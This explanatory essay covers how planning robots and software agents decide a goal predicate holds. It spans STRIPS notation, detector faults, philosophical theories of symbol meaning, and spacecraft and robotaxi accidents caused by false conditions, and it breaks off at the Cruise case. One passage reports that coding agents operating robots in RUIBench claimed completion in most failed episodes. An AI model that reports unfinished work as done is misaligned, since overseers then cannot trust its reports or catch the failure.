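# Grounding goal predicates: how agents with explicit goals decide that a goal has been achieved

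## What a goal predicate is and what decides that it holds

A goal predicate is a named condition, such as in(apple, bowl), whose truth counts as achieving a goal. Robot planning programs and a family of software agents represent their goals this way. People can read such a goal, and a program can work out which actions would bring it about. But a robot can't compare the expression directly with a kitchen, so it needs a procedure that turns camera images or other readings into a verdict it can act on. The connection between a symbol and the part of the world it stands for is called grounding, though planning researchers also use the word for the narrower task of assigning truth values to predicates from sensor data. A detector is any procedure, hand-written or learned, that performs this task by taking sensor data and returning a truth value or a probability for a predicate.

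### The planning problem

The standard notation comes from STRIPS, a problem-solving program that the Stanford Research Institute developed for its work on robots. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, represented the robot's surroundings as a set of logical statements, which they called a world model. They wrote the task of pushing a box to place b as ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which means that some u is a box and is at b. A theorem prover tried to derive this formula from the statements in the world model, and if it succeeded, the goal counted as satisfied. The test used only these statements, not observations of the boxes themselves. Nilsson and Fikes explained the link to real boxes and places only by writing that the predicates "have the obvious interpretation". Stevan Harnad later named the question of how a symbol gets any interpretation the symbol grounding problem.

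Most planners now use a simpler version without the theorem prover. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, write a planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, I, A, G⟩:

- F is a set of fluents, which *Homomorphisms and Embeddings of STRIPS Planning Models* (2024) defines as propositional variables whose values can change over time. A state s is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment.
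- I is the initial state.
- A is a set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), a list add(a) of fluents that it makes true and a list del(a) of fluents that it makes false.
- G, a subset of F, is the goal.

An action a is applicable in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it produces the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). Fluents in neither del(a) nor add(a) keep their values. A state s satisfies the goal G if G ⊆ s.

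Take a robot whose goal is G = {in(apple, bowl)}. The apple lies on the table and the gripper is empty, so I = {on-table(apple), hand-empty}. Two actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick(apple) | on-table(apple), hand-empty | holding(apple) | on-table(apple), hand-empty |
| put-in(apple, bowl) | holding(apple) | in(apple, bowl), hand-empty | holding(apple) |

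Picking gives the state {holding(apple)}, and putting gives {in(apple, bowl), hand-empty}, which contains G. The planner has its plan.

A planner that makes the closed-world assumption, which Azran and colleagues credit to the logician Raymond Reiter, lists only the fluents that are true and treats all others as false. The list therefore cannot mark a fluent as unknown.

BDI agents also use goal predicates. These programs are organised around explicit beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted), and they test their goals against a store of beliefs called the belief base. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, require only that these beliefs describe the likely state of the environment, and note that built-in assumptions about sensor accuracy sometimes fail in practice.

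### From the world to the goal test

Classical planning leaves this difficulty out. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists a complete and fully observable initial state among its assumptions. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, point to a second convenience: planners commonly assume that the robot's low-level controllers achieve the effects of each action perfectly. Together the two assumptions make the goal test trivial, because the program starts from the right state and computes every later one. A physical robot enjoys neither. It has to estimate the state, and the estimate passes through several hands:

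**world → sensor data → detector → stored fact → goal test**

Suppose the robot has just opened its gripper over the bowl. The physical state of the world at that moment, w, includes the exact positions of the apple, the bowl and the gripper. The camera turns w into a noisy image, o, from one angle, and the rim of the bowl may block its view of the apple.

The detector could be a rule of a few lines that locates the apple and the bowl in the image and returns "true" if their centres are within five centimetres of each other horizontally. It could also be a vision-language model (VLM), a learned model that takes images and text and answers in text. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, define such a detector as a function φ(o, f) that takes an observation and a fluent and returns a number between 0 and 1, or null if the observation offers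 too little evidence. To compute φ for in(apple, bowl), they would ask the model whether the apple is in the bowl, take the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and scale them to sum to one.

If φ comes out at 0.8 and the cut-off is 0.5, the program then adds in(apple, bowl) to the stored state, ŝ. (Some agents skip this rounding and keep a belief state, a probability distribution over possible states.) The closed-world assumption causes errors at this step. If the rim hides the apple and the rule finds no apple in the image, the program adds nothing to ŝ, and in(apple, bowl) then counts as false because it is missing. The null value in Azran and Keren's definition is meant to prevent this.

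The last step is the goal test, G ⊆ ŝ. This check of set membership almost never goes wrong by itself, but its result can be wrong if ŝ differs from the set of fluents that are actually true, which Azran and colleagues write as σ(w). They assume access to σ only for evaluation, and the robot never has it.

Agents evaluate preconditions through the same chain. Azran and Keren describe a robot that is putting away groceries and whose VLM gives the fluent clear(top-shelf) a probability of only 60%. If a program rounds this up to "true", the robot may try to put the milk on the top shelf and knock off a glass jar. The error in such a case comes from the initial state, even though the planning is correct.

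### Four outcomes

The goal is achieved if G ⊆ σ(w), and the agent judges it achieved if G ⊆ ŝ. The two tests can disagree, and the agent's next action depends only on the second.

| | The agent judges that the goal holds | The agent judges that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The apple is in the bowl** | Correct: the robot stops, and the work is complete | Missed success: the robot searches for the apple again, or lifts it out in order to put it back |
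| **The apple is not in the bowl** | False success: the robot stops with the work undone | Correct: the robot makes a new plan and carries on |

Telling these cases apart requires a second way to check the outcome, which is why so many of the measurements come from simulators. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) gives each simulated episode two labels, a success flag computed from the robot's sense of its own joints and an outcome read from the simulator's record of where the object is. An episode is a false success if the flag indicates success but the recorded outcome is a failure.

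A robot that misses a success keeps working and can correct the error at the next reading, but one that wrongly concludes it has succeeded stops working and usually stops checking too. In *RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that operate robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. These agents decide for themselves when an instruction is complete, without a separate goal predicate, so the figures illustrate false success but don't estimate how often it occurs with explicit goals.

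Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, introduced both errors into a single system. A VLM issued short commands to a learned controller, and a success detector decided when each command was complete and the VLM could issue the next. The researchers corrupted the detector's answers with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%, producing false successes in one set of trials and missed successes in another. At 10%, the system performed slightly better. At the higher rates, false successes reduced performance drastically, probably because the VLM moved on to a new command before the old one was finished, while missed successes reduced it only moderately.

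That last result may understate the harm of missed successes, as Hu and colleagues warn. They corrupted each check independently, so a finished command that failed one check had a good chance of passing the next. A real detector that misses the apple behind the rim in one image will tend to miss it in the next, and the command may then run on for a long time. When sensing is fast, brief errors mostly waste time. *Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds its map of the relations between objects about every 150 milliseconds. When it gets a task-relevant relation wrong, the main consequence is an unnecessary emergency stop and a new plan, with limited effect on whether the task succeeds.

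### Three kinds of fault

Any of three faults could make a robot stop while its apple is still on the table, and each needs a different repair.

The predicate may be mislabeled, meaning that its name implies more than the detector checks, or something different. For example, the five-centimetre rule above returns "true" when the apple is balanced on top of an upside-down bowl, even if the measurements are perfectly accurate. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same fault in RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark for household robots. Several of the benchmark's tasks share a placement test that checks only contact and horizontal distance, so fruit beside an overturned colander counts as being in the colander. Definitions in plain English have the same weakness. The prompt that Hu and colleagues gave their success detector explains that "put in" requires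 the object to touch the container and not the gripper, but an apple leaning against the outside of the bowl meets both requirements.

A predicate is ungrounded if sensing never decides its truth value. In the apple example, the program stores in(apple, bowl) because it has issued put-in(apple, bowl), even though the apple may have rolled off the table. Software built on STRIPS is prone to this fault. Nilsson and Fikes asked their readers to distinguish an operator, which the planner applies to a world model, from the routine that moves the robot. The list of fluents that an action makes true is part of the operator and is only a prediction. A program that copies this list into the stored state when the routine runs treats the prediction as a fact. Widely used robot software does some of this by design. ROSPlan's *Tutorial 10 Action Interface* describes a procedure in which the program writes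 the effects expected at the start of an action into its knowledge base before it calls the code that carries the action out. The executor in PlanSys2, another planning system for robots, also applies the effects of actions to the stored facts. Such a fact stays ungrounded unless a developer adds sensing that can overwrite it.

Finally, the predicate may be sound but its detector noisy. The detector tests the right condition, whether the apple is inside the bowl, but is sometimes wrong because of glare, a bad angle or a red ball that resembles an apple. Azran and colleagues give an example from a simulated household in which a radio stands behind the robot's empty gripper and the VLM classifies the robot as holding a book. The robot sets off for the bookshelf and has to plan again when it gets there.

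Perfect sensors would fix the noisy detector but not the other two faults. The success checkers that Song and colleagues audited come close to having perfect sensors, because they are hand-written rules that read the simulator's own state. These checkers score robots rather than steer them, but they have the form of a goal test. For 142 tasks in three benchmarks, a language model compared each instruction with the checker's code, proposed situations in which the two would conflict, and staged them in the simulator. A separate vision-language model then judged pictures of the scene without access to the code, and two human annotators confirmed every defect that remained.

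There were 61 checker errors across 49 of the tasks, of which 40 produce false successes and 21 produce missed ones. In 42 of the 61, the checker omits a condition that the instruction states, adds one that it does not, or accepts too large a region. These are all mislabeled predicates. In another 15, the checker treats the last command sent to the gripper as evidence of whether the gripper is open, which is an ungrounded predicate within a larger test. One such checker counted a computer mouse as placed on its stand while the closed gripper still held it 21 centimetres above, because the command to open had been sent one simulation step earlier. Relying on the command also produces missed successes. In one case, a cup stands on its coaster and the arm has withdrawn, but the checker keeps returning failure because the command stopped at 0.7 and the rule requires more than 0.8.

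To measure how much the defects mattered, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same runs again. On RoboTwin 2.0, where they covered all 50 tasks with five released robot controllers, between 3.1% and 5.6% of the verdicts changed. Their highest figure, 9.1%, comes from RoboDojo, where they ran only tasks in which they had already found a defect. These wrong verdicts occurred without any sensor noise, in code that its developers had tested mainly against demonstrations of the task done correctly.

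Operating outside a simulator adds noise to any existing faults in a robot's predicates, and robots increasingly rely on learned models to read the scene. The best learned judge of robot success in *FailBench* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.50. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on true successes and the accuracy on true failures. Two questions need an answer from the record. Since STRIPS, how often have misjudged conditions undermined explicit, correctly stated goals? And does the problem return when symbolic goals depend on learned perception?

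## Where a goal symbol gets its meaning

Calling a predicate mislabeled assumes that its name already means something. An English speaker knows what in(apple, bowl) means and can see that an apple balanced on an upside-down bowl doesn't qualify. A planner processes the expression only as a string of characters. When the detector and the English name disagree, it isn't obvious which one determines the robot's goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued about versions of this problem since the 1970s.

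### The renaming test

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), a critique of AI research, the computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to programmers calling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he argued that a researcher who uses such a name assumes what he still has to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, describes them as identifiers named after what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does, which is nearly the definition of a mislabeled predicate.

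McDermott's remedy was to replace a symbol's name with a meaningless token, such as G0034 for UNDERSTAND, and see whether the program still looked impressive. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, discusses another of his examples, a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). McDermott renamed only the last symbol, but the essay renames all three, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell from that what the program was about.

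The robot with the apple does no better. Call its four fluents G1 to G4 and its two actions A1 and A2. A1 requires G1 and G2, makes G3 true and makes G1 and G2 false. A2 requires G3, makes G4 and G2 true and makes G3 false. The robot starts in {G1, G2} with the goal {G4}, and the plan is still A1 followed by A2. But a ferry that carries one car across a river now fits the description equally well:

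| Token | In the kitchen | On the river |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | on-table(apple) | The car is on the north bank |
| G2 | hand-empty | The ferry is empty |
| G3 | holding(apple) | The car is on the ferry |
| G4 | in(apple, bowl) | The car is on the south bank |

This holds for any planning problem of the form ⟨F, I, A, G⟩. Let r be a renaming that gives each fluent its own new token. Then pre(a) ⊆ s exactly when r(pre(a)) ⊆ r(s), so a renamed action is applicable in the renamed state exactly when the original action is applicable in the original state. The renamed action produces (r(s) \ r(del(a))) ∪ r(add(a)), which is the renamed version of the original result. Applying this to each step shows that a plan reaches G exactly when its renamed version reaches r(G), so the names contribute nothing to the planner's reasoning.

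The names in a goal predicate can affect how the detector works. If the detector is a hand-written rule, a programmer can rename the fluent in both the planner and the rule, and the robot will behave as before. But if the detector is a vision-language model, the program builds the model's question from the words in the predicate. If the objects are renamed G5 and G6, the question becomes whether G5 is in G6, and the model can't tell which objects to look for. In such a robot, the names get their meaning from the model's training, not from the planner.

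### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) describes symbol systems in general, in which explicit rules combine tokens purely by their shape and people can systematically interpret the tokens as standing for objects and states of affairs. A planner fits this description, but a thermostat doesn't, because although an observer can describe it as following a rule about 70 degrees, the rule isn't written anywhere inside it. Harnad worries that the interpretation of a symbol system is "parasitic" on the meanings in its readers' heads, as the meaning of a book is.

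Harnad's example is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone learning Chinese as a second language from this dictionary alone would go from one meaningless string to another. They might conceivably succeed, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, but the cryptologists could draw on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad argues that a program that has only symbols is in the position of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone.

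The standard reply was to connect the symbols to the world "in the right way", for instance by adding a camera. Harnad thought that this hid most of the difficulty, which lies in picking out the things that the symbols refer to. He proposed building up from the senses:

1. The system forms iconic representations, which are analogue copies of what reaches its sensors. It can compare these to judge how alike two inputs are.
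2. It reduces them to categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from anything that resembles them. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features.
3. It attaches names to the categories and combines the names. A system that can recognise horses and stripes can define a zebra as "horse & stripes" and identify one at first sight.

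Detectors carry out the second step, and goals with several conditions depend on the third. A compound goal, like "zebra", inherits both the grounding and the faults of its parts. If the horse detector accepts mules, the system will take a mule under a striped blanket for a zebra.

### Error and the disjunction problem

Suppose a robot has the goal on(cup, table), and somebody leaves a magazine on the table, open to a photograph of a cup. The robot's detector returns "true" and the robot stops. It is unclear whether its goal was to have a cup on the table, or to have either a cup or a photograph of one there.

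The second answer follows from the simplest causal theory of meaning, on which a symbol represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with this theory using the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since small foxes can cause her belief, the theory implies that the belief means "a cat or a small fox is present", and so Joan is right. The theory counts every possible mistake as correct in the same way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the disjunction problem, in 1984.

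When a goal test reports success, the report is false if the goal does not hold in σ(w), the set of fluents that are actually true. Which fluents are true depends on what they mean, and someone has to decide that. If on(cup, table) means "whatever makes this detector return true", then the detector is never wrong and false success is impossible by definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds a second version of the problem. A dog causes the thought of a dog by way of an image on the retina, so a causal theory has to explain why the thought means the dog and not the image. Similarly, the output of a robot's cup detector could mean a pattern of pixels instead of a cup. The pattern is a strong candidate because some suitable pattern precedes every "true" that the detector returns, whereas a cup precedes only most of them.

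One early answer is that only causes operating under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view, count towards a symbol's meaning. This excludes the fox seen in fog, but not the photograph of a cup, which fools the detector even in perfect light. Engineers use a similar idea when they ask whether perfect sensors would remove an error, but they then have to specify what a perfect sensor would record. Pointed at the photograph, a sharper colour camera would still show a cup, while a depth camera would show a flat page.

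Fodor's own answer, first published in 1987, appeals to asymmetric dependence. If foxes trigger a symbol only because dogs do, but dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not, the symbol means "dog". A hand-written rule designed around real cups seems to fit this pattern. A detector trained on photographs is harder to classify. It arguably responds to cups because they look like its training images, and in that case its response to cups depends on its response to images, rather than the reverse.

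### Meaning from function

Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication, in which a signal R indicates a condition C only if C holds and, given suitable background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. A signal therefore can't indicate something false, so indication alone can't explain how a state can represent something mistakenly. To allow for such mistakes, Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, and a detector can have the function of indicating cups even when it responds to a photograph of one.

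Ruth Millikan, who had published a theory of this kind in 1984, derived functions mainly from a history of selection and emphasized whatever uses the representation. *Teleosemantics* explains her approach with the alarm calls of monkeys, which climb trees when they hear the call for a leopard and look up when they hear the call for an eagle. Each call represents the circumstance in which the listeners' response would help them survive. In the robot, the detector corresponds to the caller and the goal test to the listener. When the goal test finds on(cup, table), the robot stops, and stopping is appropriate only if there is a cup on the table. So the predicate means that a cup is on the table, and the photograph has caused a mistake.

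The analogy is imperfect because the robot's survival doesn't depend on the cup. Whether stopping is appropriate depends on what the robot's designers or users want. An engineer who only needs to classify failures can appeal to those wants, but philosophers who hope to explain how meaning first arises can't, because human intentions already have meaning.

The two accounts classify this one differently:

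| | Meaning from causes | Meaning from function |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's goal | A cup or a photograph of a cup on the table | A cup on the table |
| The detector's verdict | True | False |
| What went wrong | The robot correctly pursued the wrong goal | The robot made a perceptual mistake about the right goal |
| The fault | A mislabeled predicate | A noisy detector |

A symbol's function doesn't always settle what it means. According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories is that functions are themselves indeterminate. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, goes further and denies that any existing naturalistic account picks out content as precise as people ordinarily assume. For example, if developers keep a learned detector because it performs well on test photographs, they could have selected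 it for finding cups or for finding pictures of cups. The test scores fit both descriptions, and only the developers' purpose favours the first.

### Can a machine supply its own meanings?

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method, such as a classifier, for deciding whether it applies to an object. By this standard, Shakey, the robot for which researchers developed STRIPS, already had grounded symbols in the early 1970s. Steels accepts that this doesn't answer Harnad, because Nilsson and the other designers had worked out what "big" and "pyramid" meant and programmed it in. He thinks supervised learning has the same problem, since people choose the examples and supply the words.

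Steels's solution to the symbol grounding problem was to have robots invent both the categories and the words. In a guessing game, two robots look at a set of colour samples. The speaker picks one, finds a colour category that separates it from the others, and names that category. If it lacks a suitable category, it creates one, and if it lacks a word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer points to the sample it thinks the speaker means. Success strengthens the link between the word and the category and weakens competing links, while failure weakens the link they used. A population of 20 agents came to succeed in almost every game, and Steels concluded that the problem was solved.

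In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a review of eight earlier proposals, Taddeo and Floridi had set a stricter standard, the "zero semantical commitment condition". A machine may start with sensors, algorithms and other abilities, but nobody may build in meanings or supply them from outside. All eight proposals fail this condition. Harnad's fails because people select the training data if the network is supervised, and build in biases and check the output if it is unsupervised. CLARION, a system that learns from rewards, fails because its programmer decides what counts as success. Steels's colour game was not among the eight, but the objection to CLARION seems to apply to it too, since his team designed the game and the rule for winning it.

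This is a reasonable condition for a theory of where meaning comes from, but a poor specification for a household robot. Taddeo and Floridi allow that the proposals they reject may work in practice. People who write in(apple, bowl) want to supply its meaning from outside the robot. If a robot coined "wabado", an operator who found the word in its list of goals would have to work out what it referred to, as with predicates that a learning program invents.

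In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) holds that an agent has a grounded belief that a particular cup is on the table only if the cup caused the belief and the belief supports predictions about what will happen to the cup if the agent acts in various ways. Roy argues that Harnad's proposal meets only the causal condition. People may design the categories, as long as the robot itself forms, checks and maintains its beliefs about what is in front of it.

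On Roy's account, a fact that a program stores because it has issued a command isn't grounded, because it was caused by the command rather than the cup. A belief caused by a photograph of a cup isn't grounded either, but the robot could discover the mistake. If it believes there is a cup on the table, it expects its gripper to meet something solid when it closes. When the gripper closes over a magazine page and doesn't, the robot could correct its belief without asking anyone what "cup" means. However, a robot that stops as soon as its goal test succeeds never reaches for the cup, and so never tests the belief. It is more likely to catch a false precondition, because its next action depends on the precondition being true.

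### Reading and editing a goal

As long as the detector stays the same, both accounts predict the same behaviour, but they differ on which changes alter the robot's goal. Suppose its developers install a vision model that rejects photographs. If meaning comes from function, the goal is unchanged and the robot has become better at recognising when it has achieved it, whereas if meaning comes from causes, the developers have changed the goal even though the formula is the same. Either way, a person who approved the robot's goals by reading them has reason to check again after the update, because the robot will now stop in different situations.

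Editing the formula may not fix a wrong goal. If the planner allows negated conditions, an operator might change the goal to on(cup, table) ∧ ¬flat(cup). The planner will reason correctly with the new condition. But if nobody writes a detector for flat(cup), the program never stores it, the closed-world assumption makes it false, and ¬flat(cup) is always true. The operator has explained one symbol with another, like the learner with the Chinese dictionary, and the robot still stops at the magazine.

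To find out what a goal covers, the operator needs examples of what the detector accepts and rejects. *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* describes an imaginary encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script, which is useless until somebody finds a short text in both Linear A and English. A set of scenes, each marked with whether the detector accepts it, can help the operator interpret goal symbols in the same way, especially if it includes awkward cases such as the photograph and the upside-down bowl. The operator needs these examples just as much when the symbols look like English words, though it is then easier to assume that their meaning is already clear.

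## Fixed rules that turn sensor readings into conditions

Hand-written rules are the easiest detectors to inspect because an operator can read every step. Most combine a few standard parts: a threshold, a time window, a latch, a plausibility check and a vote among sensors. Each part guards against one kind of error but can introduce another.

### The parts of a rule

Suppose a robot's bowl stands on a scale, and the program stores in(apple, bowl) when the reading exceeds a threshold. An engineer takes ten readings. With an apple in the bowl, the scale shows 95, 120, 150, 170 and 190 grams. Without one, it shows 0 grams when the bowl is empty, 10 with crumbs, 60 with a spoon, 110 with a lemon and 130 with a small orange.

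| Threshold | False successes | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 g | 2 (the lemon and the orange) | 0 |
| 115 g | 1 (the orange) | 1 (the 95 g apple) |
| 140 g | 0 | 2 (the 95 g and 120 g apples) |

No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the orange outweighs the two lightest apples. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. A robot that wrongly stops rarely checks again, so its designers might choose 140 grams and accept some repeated attempts. They would need another measurement, such as colour, to reduce both errors.

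A time window requires the reading to stay above the threshold for several samples in a row. This keeps the agent from mistaking a hand that brushes against the bowl for an apple, but it also makes the agent slower to recognize a real apple.

A latch is a stored value that, once set, stays true until the program resets it. Latches are useful for events that may end before the program checks for them, such as a button press. A latch works badly for in(apple, bowl) because it stays true after somebody takes the apple out, so it shows only that the apple has been in the bowl, not that it is still there.

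A plausibility check discards readings that conflict with something the program takes for granted, such as a negative weight or a three-kilogram apple.

Finally, a rule can combine several sensors by vote. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly reports "true" in 10% of cases where the condition is false, independently of the others. A rule that requires at least two "true" reports is then wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of those cases, while a rule that accepts any one is wrong in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Accepting any one works better when the condition is true. If each sensor misses 10% of successes, that rule misses only 0.1% of them, against 2.8% for the two-of-three rule. These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, which would not hold for three scales on the same table, because a bump to the table would disturb them all.

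### Four accidents

Investigators have published detailed accounts of four accidents in which rules like these set a false condition:

| Machine | Condition judged true | What set it | True state | Action that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 (probable cause) | A leg has touched the ground | A brief signal as the legs unfolded, kept by a latch | 40 m up | The engines shut down |
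| Schiaparelli, 2016 | The capsule is low and slow enough to stop its thrusters | A negative altitude, computed after a sensor went out of range | 3.7 km up | The thrusters stopped after 3 seconds |
| Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023 | The altitude is zero | An estimate that ran on after a filter rejected a correct reading | About 5 km up | The lander descended slowly until its fuel ran out |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | The collision was a side impact | A wrong position for the pedestrian | The pedestrian was under the car | The car pulled over and dragged her |

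These machines ran condition-triggered control logic, in which engineers decide beforehand which action each condition will start. None of them was a general planner, but a planner also acts on its stored state. If that state wrongly contains "landed", a planner will shut down the engines just as a fixed sequence does. The four cases show how such errors arise, but estimating how often they occur would require failure counts across whole fleets.

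### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. It was designed to send no data during its descent, so a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, had to infer the cause from the software and from tests of the landing legs. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the board had "little doubt" that the engines shut down too early, though it rated six other failure modes as plausible.

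Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might overturn. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, and two consecutive touchdown readings set a stored indicator for that leg to "true". One true indicator was enough to stop the engines, because a tilted lander might touch down on one leg first. The software was to act on the indicators only after the radar had measured an altitude of 40 metres.

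The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, and tests showed that this movement usually produced a brief false touchdown signal. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software set the touchdown indicator to true, and no code reset it when the signal stopped. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked the sensors and marked as failed any that was already reporting touchdown. The false signal had stopped by then, so the sensor passed. The software was programmed to shut down the engines when the indicator was true and the sensor was healthy, and both conditions were now met. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, roughly nine times the planned speed.

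The indicator was named as a predicate for the leg being on the ground, but the code checked only whether the sensor had given two touchdown readings in a row at any time since monitoring began. The health check couldn't detect this fault because it examined the current reading, and the fault was in the stored value. Engineers had some confidence in the design because the software had correctly ignored a permanently stuck-on sensor in a test.

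Engineers later measured the false signals on a lander intended for 2001, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. JPL gives durations of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds for the three legs in the first test, and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. A signal must last at least 10 milliseconds to cover two readings, and one of 20 or more always does. Between those limits, whether it covers two depends on when the readings are taken. One leg would have shut down the engines in the first test, and two legs in the second.

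By these figures, a different window or vote would have helped little. Requiring four consecutive readings would have rejected all six signals, since four readings span 30 milliseconds. But it could have taken up to 40 milliseconds to recognise a real landing, leaving only 10 to stop the engines. A two-of-three vote would have prevented the shutdown in the first test but not in the second. The errors weren't independent, because all three legs unfolded at about the same time.

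The project had several chances to find the fault. A system requirement barred the software from using the touchdown data until shortly before landing, but the software specification omitted this requirement. In June 1998, engineers unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were miswired and no signal got through. The engineers corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but didn't unfold the legs again. The error came to light during a test on the 2001 lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early and let go of it, but the engines shut down anyway.

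### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to practise landing on Mars. The lander transmitted data during its descent on 19 October 2016, so Tolker-Nielsen (2017) could report the failure second by second in *ExoMars 2016*.

When the parachute opened, the capsule swung faster than its gyroscope could measure, and the sensor raised a saturation flag. While the flag was up, the guidance software calculated the capsule's orientation as if it were rotating steadily at the maximum measurable rate, although it was actually swinging back and forth. The calculated orientation was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the capsule were hanging almost upside down. The project team expected the flag to stay up for only 15 milliseconds. The inquiry board concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if that had been true.

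The wrong orientation then corrupted the altitude. A radar measured the distance r to the ground along the capsule's axis, and the software computed the altitude as

h = r cos θ,

where θ is the estimated angle between that axis and the vertical. For a capsule hanging straight down at 3.7 kilometres, θ should be zero and h should be 3.7 kilometres. With θ at 165 degrees, the cosine is −0.97 and h comes out at about −3.6 kilometres, far below the ground.

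The software checked the radar's measurements against those from the gyroscope and accelerometers, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had expected only the radar to fail, and they knew the capsule couldn't land without it. So after the time limit, the program accepted the radar data anyway and kept combining them with the wrong orientation.

The capsule released its parachute because its computed altitude was below the release limit. It then fired its thrusters, which were set to stop when its energy, calculated from altitude and speed, fell below a threshold. In Martian gravity, an altitude of −3.6 kilometres corresponds to roughly −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at 150 metres per second, the speed at which the capsule later hit the ground, its motion would have added only about 11,000. The condition was therefore true immediately, and the thrusters stopped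 after 3 seconds, the shortest time the software allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. While still falling, the capsule switched on its surface equipment.

Here the predicates had suitable names and tested roughly the right conditions, but the detector gave them a wrong altitude. A sensor with a wider range would have prevented the error. However, the capsule already had evidence that its estimated orientation was impossible, because its radar was receiving echoes from the ground, which it couldn't have done while pointing at the sky.

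### Hakuto-R Mission 1

On 26 April 2023, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace was descending towards a site inside the Moon's Atlas crater. As it crossed the rim, the ground below dropped by about three kilometres, and its altimeter correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude. ispace (2023) found that the software classified this reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the altimeter's data.

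The company had added this filter to protect the lander from a faulty altimeter. In simplified form, such a rule accepts a measured altitude m only if |m − e| is below some limit, where e is the lander's own estimate. This works when e is nearly right and a faulty sensor occasionally produces a wild value. But when e is wrong, the filter rejects the measurements that could correct it, so the gap remains and the next reading fails too. Mehta (2023) suggests in *Moon Monday #129* that the software kept rejecting the altimeter for another reason, presumably because it had classified the instrument as broken. In that case, the classification acted as a latch on the condition "the altimeter has failed".

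From that point on, the lander's altitude estimate was close to an ungrounded quantity, because no measurement of the distance to the ground could change it. The estimate reached zero while the lander was still about five kilometres up. The lander had slowed to less than one metre per second, as planned for the final approach, and kept descending at that speed. It would have needed at least 83 minutes to reach the ground, but its fuel ran out long before then and it fell.

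ispace had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. According to Mehta, the company had tested the software extensively for a site on a plain, and its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said that it chose Atlas only a month before the launch in December 2022. The limit in the filter therefore contained an unstated assumption about how fast the terrain could change, and the new route broke it.

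Mars Polar Lander's rule for accepting radar data had a similar weakness. JPL found that certain false mismatches between measured and computed velocity could have forced the lander to attempt a landing without radar. The board considered such a landing extremely unlikely to succeed.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the subsequent events from a legal report that Cruise commissioned and the technical analysis published with it.

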